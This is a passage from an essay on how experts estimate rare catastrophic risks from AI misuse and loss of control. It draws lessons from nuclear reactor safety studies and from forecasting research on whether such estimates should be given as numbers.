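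Secret information is a harder problem, because developers and intelligence agencies won't tell a panel everything they know. Experts can learn even public facts too late. In the 2025 biorisk study, most experts expected AI to gain abilities between 2030 and 2040 that a model already had.

Conditional questions partly solve this problem. An expert who is asked what would follow if a model passed a given test doesn't need to know whether any model has passed it, but still needs to know how many groups are seeking a biological weapon and how close they have come. A government could put that question to a second panel with security clearance and publish only the range of its estimates. Outsiders couldn't check the panel's reasons, but for biological attacks they often can't anyway, because explaining in detail why a step is easy could help someone carry it out.

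### The record in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have worked with estimates of rare accidents for half a century. The American *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, combined records of equipment failures with engineers' judgement and put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Three years later, a review group led by Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, and a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted that March.

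By early 2011, commercial reactors around the world had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, they should have had about 0.7. The usual count is five: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. A single tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so it is fairer to count them as one accident. That leaves three accidents, or one per 4,800 reactor-years, which is about four times the estimated rate. The comparison is rough, since Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design.

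An error of a factor of four is respectable for an event that rare, and much smaller than the gaps between AI experts' estimates. The study also identified small leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, which was useful regardless of the total. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Regulators would have gained more from following up that finding than from arguing about whether the figure should be one in 20,000 or one in 5,000.

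The NRC later made its use of experts more formal. For NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of five nuclear plants, it trained panels in probability, divided the questions into parts and recorded the experts' reasons and disagreements. In the 1990s, it worked with the European Commission on panels whose estimates included how a radioactive plume would spread. Researchers could compare some of those estimates with field experiments, which gave the panels feedback that isn't available for estimates of whole accidents.

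This record gives limited support for using the same methods on AI. Reactor engineers could count failures across thousands of pumps and valves, and the underlying physics did not change. Analysts of AI misuse have comparable data for a few steps of common cyberattacks and almost none for biology. Unlike equipment failures, misuse also involves attackers who deliberately choose the weakest point. AI analysts can best borrow the practice of breaking a harm into parts, testing those that can be tested, and writing down the reasons for their estimates of the rest.

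### Judgement without numbers

Experts can make a numerical estimate of a rare harm easier to examine by giving a scenario, a range and the steps behind it. Many people conclude from the weaknesses above that experts shouldn't put numbers on such risks at all. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a probability that AI destroys humanity. Harford's example is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. A bare figure like this has no scenario, range or recorded steps, so another expert can't find the point of disagreement. Harford's criticism applies with less force to an estimate that includes all three.

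Experts who avoid numbers still make a judgement, but a vaguer one. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader may take that to mean 1% and another 30%, so nobody can tell whether it conflicts with the institute's 0.3% or score it later. A company that decides a model gives novices no "meaningful uplift" has the same problem. Its staff have still judged how many novices would try and how many would succeed, and they may be as overconfident as any panel.

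There is some evidence that experts can lose information when they use vague words to avoid false precision. To examine the complaint that numerical estimates give foreign-policy analysis an illusion of rigour, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded more than 800,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into the broad bands that intelligence agencies express in words, such as "likely". The rounded forecasts were less accurate. But the questions resolved within months or a few years and seldom concerned one-in-10,000 events, so the finding doesn't show that precise estimates of catastrophe are any good.

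Writing an estimate down as a number also lets forecasters measure their mistakes. Many who had expected language models to help novices in Active Site's laboratory trial lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing how far off they had been.
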